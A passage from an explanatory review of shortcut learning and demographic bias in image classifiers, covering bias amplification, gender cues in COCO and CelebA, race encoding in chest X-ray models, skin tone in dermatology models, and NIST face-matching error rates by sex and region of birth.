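b = pictures of women cooking / (pictures of women cooking + pictures of men cooking)

A score above 0.5 means that the activity goes with women more often than with men. Bias amplification is the increase in this score from the training pictures to the model's predictions on new ones. The average over all activities is

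mean bias amplification = (1/N) × Σ (b in predictions − b in training)

where N is the number of activities, and the sum uses, for each activity, the gender that it goes with more often in training.

Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but only 16% in the model's predictions. The score for women therefore rose from about 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17. Men's share of people serving fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Amplification was usually much smaller, averaging 0.050 for the activities in imSitu and 0.036 for the objects in COCO, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. It was larger where the training set was already skewed, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects with a training score above 0.7.

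Guessing could account for results like these. Suppose the model correctly identifies the cook's gender in half of the cooking pictures and answers "woman" in the rest, because most cooks in training were women. It would then predict "woman" about 83% of the time. When the picture is unclear, "woman" is the most accurate guess, just as the lipstick rule is the most accurate rule for its training set, but all the resulting mistakes would be men labelled as women.

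The model in this experiment predicted the person's gender along with the activity, and its design explicitly included how often the two occurred together. The result therefore shows that this kind of model can amplify a correlation when gender is one of its outputs. An object detector that does not output gender might behave differently.

### Balancing the dataset by gender

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) removed gender from the task and trained models only to label the objects in COCO or the activities in imSitu. To test whether the models' outputs still carried information about gender, the researchers trained a second network, called an attacker, to predict the person's gender from those outputs alone. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

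Correct labels also give gender away, because women and men appear with different objects. The attacker's accuracy on the true labels is the dataset leakage, and its accuracy on the model's outputs is the model leakage. Models make mistakes, so for a fair comparison the researchers added random errors to the true labels until they were no more accurate than the model. They then defined

bias amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

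Next they discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and with men.

| Training set | Women / men | Leakage from true labels | Same, with random errors | Leakage from model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 6,601 / 16,225 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
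| imSitu, original | 10,102 / 14,199 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

In the balanced sets, the attacker could learn almost nothing about gender from the labels but could still guess it from the model's outputs. Amplification was about the same as before.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used features nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, but children often appear in the cooking images. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing cannot prevent this unless someone thinks to label the children.

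In the balanced sets, women and men were equally common overall and for each label, so the leakage that remained can be explained by shortcuts based on correlated cues but not by a shortage of one gender.

However, the amplification figures probably overstate the problem, because the attacker received true labels as yes-or-no answers but the model's outputs as numerical scores, which contain more information. If a model gives "handbag" a slightly higher score whenever a woman is present, the attacker can use that difference even if the model's final answer is always "no handbag". In COCO, balancing did lower the attacker's accuracy on the model's outputs by seven points. Amplification stayed level only because leakage from the labels fell by about as much. Leakage is not an error rate, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the models performed worse for women or for men.

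### Why masking people leaves gender in the picture

If balancing fails, an alternative is to hide the people, which Wang and colleagues did by blacking out parts of the pictures for both training and testing. In COCO, covering only the faces reduced amplification from 9.9 points to 9.3, and covering each person with a black rectangle reduced it to 5.3. In imSitu, the rectangles reduced it from 20.5 to 10.1. About half of the amplification remained when no part of the person was visible. The rectangles also hid objects that people were holding or standing near, and the models became noticeably worse at recognising objects.

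Meister, Zhao and colleagues, in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the information that survives this kind of masking by training classifiers to predict the gender label of the person in a picture after removing most of the picture. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "woman" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man, and guessing would give 50%.

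| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's outline, filled in white on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
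| A white rectangle the size of the person, on black | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

A classifier can predict gender better than chance from just three numbers describing an image's average colour. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men in COCO are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up, so that their skin, often light, fills more of the picture. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects that predicted men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears were among those that predicted women. Such stereotyped objects were not necessary, though, since a random selection of 30 of the 80 object types gave an AUC of 66.8%.

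These results explain why masking fails. Blacking out a person's exact shape leaves the outline of their hair and clothes. A rectangle hides the outline but not the person's size, and in COCO women take up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for men. Both masks leave the scene and the objects visible, and removing those as well would remove what the model is meant to recognise, such as a skateboard.

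The traces also appear in OpenImages, another large collection, where average colour gave an AUC of 59.1%. A classifier trained on masked COCO pictures still did better than chance on masked OpenImages pictures, at 60.7%.

An AUC of 58% is a weak signal, and a classifier trained to detect gender will find traces that an object detector might never use. Meister and colleagues make this point and do not claim that every trace leads to unequal performance. But the experiments on balanced and masked pictures show that information about gender reaches the outputs of models trained only on objects or activities. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that anyone could remove every correlated cue from a set of everyday photographs.

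### Noisy labels and 180 blond men

The CelebA results depend on the dataset's hair labels. CelebA's creators hired a professional labelling company to produce them but did not describe its methods. When two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA faces for Wu and colleagues, they disagreed about blond hair in 101 cases and about "male" in 23. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports a human check that found CelebA's labels 85% accurate across all attributes.

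Labels are less reliable in borderline cases. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) compared the hair labels of 3,839 difficult pictures with classifications from BLIP, a model that links images and text. The classifications differed from 1,679 of the labels. In a small sample of these mismatches, some labels were plainly wrong, and in others the hair colour was debatable.

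Even rare labelling mistakes can distort results for a small group. The test set has 7,535 non-blond men. If annotators had wrongly labelled 1% of that number "blond", that would be about 75 people, or two-fifths of the 180 men labelled blond. A network that correctly classified them as not blond would be marked wrong. The actual number is probably smaller, because Qwen2-VL also classified nearly 97% of the 180 men as blond. Still, some of the measured failure on blond men may be disagreement about what counts as blond.

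The test group has 180 pictures, so each one changes the result by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for their tuned result of 47.8%, so the true figure could easily be between about 41% and 55%. That range assumes the pictures are independent, but CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average. The test group may therefore contain far fewer than 180 different men, and a few unusual haircuts could move the result. This uncertainty is small compared with the gap between 48% and 95%, but it matters when researchers compare methods that differ by two or three points.

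Researchers also need blond men in the validation set, the pictures they use to choose settings before the final test, but CelebA's validation set has only 182. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, built small, heavily skewed versions of several datasets, including the one for the hair-colour task. They kept the skew in the validation pictures too, as a developer with limited data would have to. This left too few examples from the rare groups to choose between models reliably.

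### From the experiment to deployed systems

Researchers use blond hair in CelebA because its correlation with gender is unusually strong, and some strengthen it further. *HSFM* describes a version with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women, so the odds of being blond are 2,500 times as high for women as for men. Such an extreme correlation makes a shortcut easier to detect, but it provides little evidence of how often shortcuts arise in ordinary training data.

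Experiments with a planted or selected correlation show what a model can learn, but a deployed model may have had different training pictures, a different design and later corrections. Qwen2-VL had almost no gender gap on the hair-colour task that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fails, so a fault found in one model may be absent from another. Qwen2-VL could still have other shortcuts that this task does not test.

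The same caution applies to the commercial gender classifiers. The experiments make it credible that these classifiers learned to rely on make-up or hair length, since networks readily learn such cues when they correlate with gender in the training data. An outsider would need the companies' training pictures, with labels for make-up, hair length and gender, to calculate how strong the correlation was, as one can for blond hair.

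## Evidence from inside models and from medical images

A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and its final layer combines those numbers into an answer. To test whether the representation encodes an attribute such as gender, researchers usually keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new final layer, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the same numbers. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the attribute. But the original final layer may not use that information, so encoding alone does not show that the model has learned a shortcut.

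Research on medical images has gone furthest in separating what a model encodes from what it uses, partly because hospital records list each patient's sex, age, race and diagnosis. The distinction also matters for patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if those patients belonged to an under-served group, such as Black or female patients. X-rays do not show skin colour, so X-ray studies use the race in the patient's record, whereas researchers can study skin tone directly in photographs of skin.

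### Recovering race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

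The researchers then tested whether other differences between patients could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the X-rays. Black patients have denser bones on average, but the AUC for identifying them was still about 0.95 after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, which show bone.

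The information was spread across the image, and networks were usually almost as accurate when given only a ninth of it. They did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they stayed accurate after a filter removed so much that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Nobody has identified the cue, and masking part of the image would not remove it, just as masking people did not remove gender from everyday photographs.

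Other kinds of scan may contain less information about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. Their predictions of race were much weaker and did not transfer well. The study attributes the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in a hospital's records.

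### Encoding without use

A network trained to diagnose disease might not use the features that help a network predict race, so Gichoya and colleagues also probed a disease-detection model. They found that it encoded race even though race and disease were only weakly correlated, and concluded that such models are at risk of using race in their diagnoses.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that a probe cannot establish this, because two tasks can share features without sharing answers. Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary evenly around zero, and that

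disease is present if x₁ + x₂ > 0

the patient is in group A if x₁ − x₂ > 0

A model needs both numbers to diagnose the disease, and a probe can use the same two numbers to recover the group perfectly. But the sum x₁ + x₂ is equally likely to be positive in either group, so the diagnosis contains no information about the group. The probe succeeds only because it learns new weights, +1 and −1 instead of the model's +1 and +1. If disease and group both depended on x₁ + x₂, a model trained to predict one would also predict the other.

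Networks can encode patient characteristics even without medical training, because representations that distinguish many kinds of picture will also distinguish many kinds of patient. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed X-rays through six networks, four of them trained on everyday pictures instead of medical images. Probes distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of at least 0.71 in every network.

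Glocker and colleagues also point out that some of the measured gap between groups comes from the test set. In CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. Fluid around the lungs appears in 33% of Black patients' scans and 41% of White patients' scans. When they resampled the test images to correct for such differences, the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

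### Shortcut testing

Shortcut testing examines whether a model uses an attribute by changing how strongly the model encodes it and measuring how the model's errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed the method mainly on age in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Age is a hard case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so a model's use of it may be justified.

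The first step is to train an ordinary diagnostic model and use a probe to measure how strongly it encodes age. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, the probe's age estimates were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The diagnostic model therefore encoded age weakly.

The second step is to measure unfairness, here how steeply the true and false positive rates change with age. The ordinary models' performance differed by about 11–22% per decade of life.

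In the third step, the researchers trained many new versions of the model, each with a second output that predicts age. The layers that both outputs share receive the update

gradient from the diagnosis + λ × gradient from the age prediction

A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, while a negative λ reverses the age gradient and removes information about age. Brown and colleagues trained five models at each of 25 values of λ.

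Finally, they probed all 125 models and calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. If models that encode age more strongly are also consistently less fair, the test indicates a shortcut. They repeated the test after widening the age difference between ill and healthy patients in the training data from 3 years to 11, and after removing it. They also tested race in a model that detects enlarged hearts, and age in a model that diagnoses skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means stronger encoding went with greater unfairness.

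| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age difference widened | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age difference removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

On the altered data, the test correctly detected a strong shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the correlation and none where they had removed it. The results also show that a probe reveals little on its own. Among models that encoded age equally well, with an error of about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the widened data.

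Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model's unfairness does not seem to come from a shortcut, because changing how the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on fairness (a correlation of 0.18). A shortcut had been plausible because patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Something else must cause most of the unfairness, perhaps a shortage of older patients with acne. But 0.18 is hardly smaller than the correlation of 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the X-ray model, so a small shortcut could be present in both models or in neither.

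Even with a positive result, the shortcut may cause only part of the unfairness. When the age difference was widened, the models that encoded age most weakly were still about half as unfair as the ordinary model. Removing information about age can also remove information about disease, and a less accurate model may have smaller gaps because it does worse for everyone. Lower accuracy is a less likely explanation for race and enlarged hearts, where some versions were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate.

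### Thousands of X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, twelve settings per method and three random starting points. Three tasks were to detect a disease, and the fourth was to identify X-rays with no finding. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease. For age, this gap reached 30 percentage points.

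Models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises in an exact straight line with the strength of the encoding.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are high, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Their models differed in several ways at once, including how fast they learned and how strongly training penalised large weights. These settings might affect both encoding and fairness without one causing the other. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding more directly, so their study provides better evidence of cause,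 although they tested fewer combinations.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The most accurate models on the Boston images were also the most accurate on the others. But in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer on the Boston images were less fair on the others, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. One model trained at Stanford missed disease equally often in women and men there. On the Boston X-rays, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

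We would expect this of a shortcut, since a correlation in one hospital's records may not hold in another's. It could also happen if the second hospital's images of women were less like the training images. When data from only one hospital was available, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model that was fairest at the original hospital. This finding also supports the shortcut explanation.

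### Removing an attribute from the representation

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a general-purpose X-ray model encoded race and other attributes far better than radiologists could judge them, and had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did. These two findings don't by themselves show that encoding the attributes caused the larger gaps. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of causal inference on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR.

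They predicted each number in a network's representation from an attribute, such as race, and subtracted the prediction. They then trained a new final layer on what was left and calculated

dependence = AUC with the attribute − AUC without it

They did this for 24 attributes, 10 X-ray findings and the six networks. Probes recovered sex with an average AUC of 0.94, but removing it reduced diagnostic accuracy by less than 0.001. For race, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.77, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 0.018, about twelve times as much as removing race. The effect of removing an attribute depended mostly on how strongly it correlated with the finding in the patients' records.

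The AUC for diagnosis still differed widely across four racial groups, by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow this gap. Kim and colleagues found that the gap followed differences between the groups in how common each finding was.

This need not contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to the disease score of every White patient. The order of the scores within each group stays the same, so each group's AUC does not change. But with one threshold for everyone, the model now detects more disease in White patients than in Black patients. Yang and colleagues' measure would register this gap. Their networks also learned to diagnose from the X-rays themselves, whereas Kim and colleagues trained only the final layer.

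The subtraction was also incomplete, because it removes only the information that a weighted sum of the numbers can recover. A small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The results are good evidence that a simple final layer gains little accuracy from race, but weaker evidence about networks that can use race in more complicated ways.

### Brain scans with a built-in imbalance

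Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, applied the method of the blond-hair experiments to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They first confirmed that networks could recover sex and race from scans in three collections after software had removed the skull. They then built training sets in which most people with Alzheimer's belonged to one group, such as one sex, and most healthy people belonged to another. They reversed this imbalance in the test set.

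For sex, the model performed markedly worse than one whose training and test sets had similar proportions. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as it would if the model used sex as a shortcut. The overall proportion of people with Alzheimer's did not change, so it cannot explain the result. But the model also had fewer examples of the rare combinations to learn from.

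The evidence for race is weaker. The collection included too few Black people to create an equally strong imbalance, and the drop was smaller. One network did much worse at recognising Alzheimer's in Black patients, but the researchers think this may be because it had trained on so few of them, in which case the cause would be a lack of data rather than a shortcut.

They also compared heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to an answer. They ranked brain regions by heat for each model, then tested whether the regions that gained importance under biased training were those that mattered for predicting sex or race. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, and 0.32 and 0.08 for race.

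These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because both sides of the comparison subtract the same baseline ranking. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between unrelated rankings of equal spread. Three of the six comparisons passed a further test that the researchers ran to account for this. The changes in accuracy are better evidence of a shortcut than the heatmaps.

### A shortcut or a real difference in risk

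Some diseases are more common in one group. Brown and colleagues mention that melanoma, a skin cancer, is more common in people with lighter skin, and that raised scars called keloids are more common in people with darker skin. A model that ignored skin tone could therefore be less accurate.

Suppose that at a certain clinic 10% of suspicious moles on light skin are melanomas, compared with 1% on dark skin. A particular mole has an appearance that is 20 times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles:

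Light skin: odds of 1/9 × 20 = 2.2, or a 69% chance of melanoma

Dark skin: odds of 1/99 × 20 = 0.2, or a 17% chance

A model that reports any mole with a chance of disease above 50% would report this one on light skin and not on dark skin. This is a shortcut if the 10% and 1% reflect only how someone collected the training pictures, but not if they are correct for the clinic where doctors use the model, because the correlation still holds there. The model's internals would be the same in both cases, so no probe or heatmap can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires data on how common the disease is among the patients the model will serve.

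Using a real difference in risk can still harm people. The model in this example would miss a larger share of melanomas on dark skin than on light skin, and so fail equalised odds. A clinic could reduce the harm by doing biopsies at a lower predicted probability, since a 17% chance of cancer is a good reason for one.

To allow for such cases, Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Under this definition, someone has to decide how large a gain in accuracy is considerable. Yang and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with race. It may predict a disease through poverty or access to care, and that relationship can change from one place or decade to another, so a rule that is sound in one hospital may be a shortcut in another.

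### Skin tone in dermatology models

Most collections of skin photographs contain few pictures of dark skin. Groh and colleagues (2021) and Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) both found that diagnostic models performed worse on darker skin. Daneshjou and colleagues used a set of clinical photographs chosen for its diversity. As with gender classifiers, the gap could come from a shortage of examples, differences in how disease looks on dark skin, or a shortcut.

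Skin photographs contain shortcuts. Dermatologists place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the image is correlated with cancer. Some instruments darken the corners of the image, which reveals the clinic it came from. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, even though the researchers had erased the lesion from every image.

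Attia and Mukherjee tested whether the skin around a lesion has a similar effect. They trained a network to recognise melanoma in HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 close-up photographs, mostly of light skin. They then repainted the skin around 150 lesions in six tones, from very light to deep brown. The network's classification changed in 19.8% of cases.

To reduce this, they trained a new version on the original pictures plus copies repainted to show the same lesion on a different skin tone. Software found the lesions using heatmaps from the first network, after suppressing the corner where rulers usually appear. Repainting changed only 5.4% of the new version's answers, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was about the same, at 83.6% compared with 84.8%.

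The first network evidently responded to the edit, but the edit changed more than skin tone. The software's outlines overlapped poorly with the dermatologists', averaging 0.42 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so repainting often changed part of the lesion or left some of the original skin. The new version had also trained on pictures edited in the same way, so it may have become less sensitive to the editing itself.

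A control experiment suggests that the skin colours did not matter. Training with random backgrounds that did not resemble any skin tone gave 81.6% accuracy on repainted test pictures, compared with 81.0% for training with skin-tone backgrounds. The method seems to teach a network to ignore whatever surrounds the lesion.

Results on real dark skin are the most informative. Attia and Mukherjee used 100 photographs from other collections, half of them showing melanomas. They also separated the photographs that were statistically similar to the training data from those that were not. The last column of the table can be derived from the two before it.

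| Training | Ordinary test | Dark skin, all 100 | Dark skin, 63 familiar | Dark skin, 37 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,548 pictures, half melanoma | 84.8% | 64% | 81.0% | 35% |
| The same, plus repainted copies | 83.6% | 66% | 79.4% | 43% |
| 6,998 pictures, 11% melanoma | 74.3% | 82% | 85.7% | 76% |

Repainting improved accuracy on dark skin by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the colour of the surrounding skin had caused most of the errors, the gain should have been much larger. The lesion itself may look different on dark skin, and repainting leaves it as it looked on a light-skinned patient.

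The network trained on the larger set did better on dark skin than on the ordinary test. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its training pictures were more varied. That points towards scarcity, though the two training sets also differed in their share of melanomas, and 100 pictures are too few to be sure. Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to blame a model for failing on pictures unlike its training data. For a dark-skinned patient, however, a model that has never trained on similar pictures is just as dangerous as one that relies on a shortcut.

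### Heatmaps and region rankings for faces

Heatmaps are the usual way to look for shortcuts in face classifiers. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly each feature inside the network raises the score for an answer, and marks where in the picture those features are active. Each heatmap applies to a single picture, and heatmaps can vary a good deal from one face to the next.

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, combine the heatmaps of a whole test set. Their tool divides every face into 19 regions, such as hair, lips, skin and earrings, and calculates

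region score = total heat in the region / number of pixels in the region

It averages this score over all the pictures that contain the region, then ranks the regions. It also displays the small image patches with the most heat, because a high rank for "hair" could be due to either its colour or its length.

To test the tool, the researchers trained classifiers on CelebA pictures in which a cue matched gender, or age, 99% of the time. The table gives the rank of the region containing the cue.

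| Planted cue | Rank in gender classifier | Rank in age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

FaceX did worst on eyeglasses and earrings in the gender classifiers. For eyeglasses, the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest. These regions are next to the glasses or behind them, so the heatmap may have been too coarse to separate them from the glasses. For earrings, the lips ranked highest. Women who wear earrings in CelebA often wear lipstick too, and the network may have used the lipstick because it was easier to learn.

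If the network used eyeglasses, the tool identified the wrong region. If the network used lipstick instead of earrings, the tool was right and the researchers' expectation was wrong. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use a planted correlation, so the ranks are not a strict test of accuracy. Adding or removing the earrings in the test pictures would show whether the network used them.

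The same problem is worse with two planted cues. FaceX ranked at least one of them first in 11 of 12 experiments, but ranked both in the top three in only four. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a cue.

In two gender classifiers with no planted cue, the lips ranked first for the one trained on CelebA and 13th for the one trained on the more balanced FairFace collection. This suggests that reliance on the lips depends on the training pictures, and it fits the finding that lips were among the features that are enough for a classifier to label a face "woman". But a heatmap over the lips cannot show whether the classifier is using lipstick or the shape of the mouth.

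Hair ranked 18th of 19 for the CelebA classifier and 16th for the FairFace one, although other evidence suggests that hair length affects gender classification. The scoring method may partly explain these low ranks. It divides by the number of pixels, and hair covers a large area, so hair gets a low score if only its outline matters.

### Several shortcuts in one model

An average over a test set can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore sort the heatmaps of individual pictures into recurring patterns instead of averaging them. Their method also compares three models, whereas FaceX examines one. The first is the model under investigation, such as one that labels hair as blond. The second learns the same task from pictures balanced by gender, and the third learns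 to predict gender.

For each picture, the method ranks the cells of a grid by heat in each of the three models. It then removes from the hair model's and gender model's rankings whatever the balanced hair model's ranking can predict, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means that the hair model and the gender model share something that the balanced model lacks. The cells that contribute most to the correlation form a map of the possible shortcut, and an algorithm sorts the maps into eight groups. FaceX can show that lips matter, but this method can also indicate whether they matter in the same way as they would for predicting gender.

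The researchers trained the hair model on images of 4,500 blond women, 4,500 non-blond men, 500 blond men and 500 non-blond women. Its accuracy differed by 24 or 28 points between the best and worst groups, depending on the type of network. For the balanced model, the difference was 7 or 5 points. Balancing removed most of the correlation between gender and hair colour, but it also nearly tripled the number of blond men, so it reduced any scarcity as well.

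The possible shortcuts were mainly in the lower part of the picture, which contains clothing and background, while the evidence for hair colour was in the hair. Of the ten pictures most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model misclassified nine. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, the researchers trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs using data in which the diagnosis correlated with sex. The possible shortcuts were around the shadow of the breasts and below the lungs, which is anatomically plausible.

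To check the maps, the researchers covered an eighth of each picture and remeasured the gap between the best and worst groups. A negative number in the table means the gap shrank. The figures are for one network type, ResNet-50, with maps made for each group of pictures.

| Area covered | Change in gap, hair colour | Change in gap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shortcut | +1.2 points | −5.9 points |
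| Evidence for the task | +42.2 points | +5.4 points |
| Random | +10.9 points | −5.7 points |

Covering the hair made the model far worse at distinguishing hair colour for some groups, so the maps had located the intended feature. Covering the possible shortcut did not make the hair model fairer, and on X-rays it helped no more than covering random areas. The model may have used the same information about gender from elsewhere in the picture, or the maps may have marked areas that it did not depend on. Black patches also make pictures unlike anything in the training data, which could hide a real improvement.

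The maps are also weak evidence of cause because an area can count towards a shortcut when it matters less than expected to both the hair model and the gender model, as well as when it matters more. The researchers warn against reading the maps as a measure of what causes the answer. The groups were better for finding errors, since the 20% of new pictures with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the model's mistakes. But an auditor still has to choose the attribute in advance and have labels for it.

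## Tests of face matching and age checks in use

A face-matching system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. ArcFace, a well-known free matcher, takes a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, produces 512 numbers, and compares two such lists, u and v, by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies each number in u by its counterpart in v and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers in each list. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

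Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison. A police system may instead search a whole database, called a gallery, for anyone who resembles the person in a new photograph, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake. If every comparison has the same independent probability f of a false match, the chance that a search of N people produces at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

False matches and false non-matches harm people differently. In Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contrasts a false non-match on a phone, which may only require a second attempt, with a false match in a search, which puts someone on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. A false non-match can even help the person in the picture, such as a criminal whom the police fail to identify. A false match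 in a police search usually harms someone else, whose photograph happened to be in the gallery.

### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

NIST tests algorithms that developers send to it. Its 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government databases. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, interprets the results in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It highlights one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for White men, which must therefore have been 0.01%.

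The association points out that all these rates are low. That is a fair answer for unlocking a phone, but small differences grow when a search compares one face with many. By the formula above, searching for a White man in a gallery of 1,000 other White men would produce a false match 9.5% of the time. Searching for a Black woman in a gallery of 1,000 other Black women would produce one 63% of the time.

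NIST now publishes its results on web pages that it updates as new algorithms arrive. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a search test with a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at US borders. The new photographs are of higher quality, like those in visa applications. NIST has no ethnicity records for these people, so it uses country of birth and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. It groups these countries into East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe.

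In one of its examples, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. The groups differ in size, however, and a larger group offers more chances for a false match. If most false matches are within a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, we can correct for this roughly:

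| Women born in | Number in gallery | False matches, relative to Eastern Europe | The same, adjusted for group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 | about 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 | about 50 |

The adjustment reduces one ratio and raises the other. The two examples seem to come from different algorithms, so they do not show which group fares worse. NIST also gives an example in which the rate was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women. Gaps of fiftyfold or more are therefore avoidable, but a buyer who chooses an algorithm by its average accuracy could miss them.

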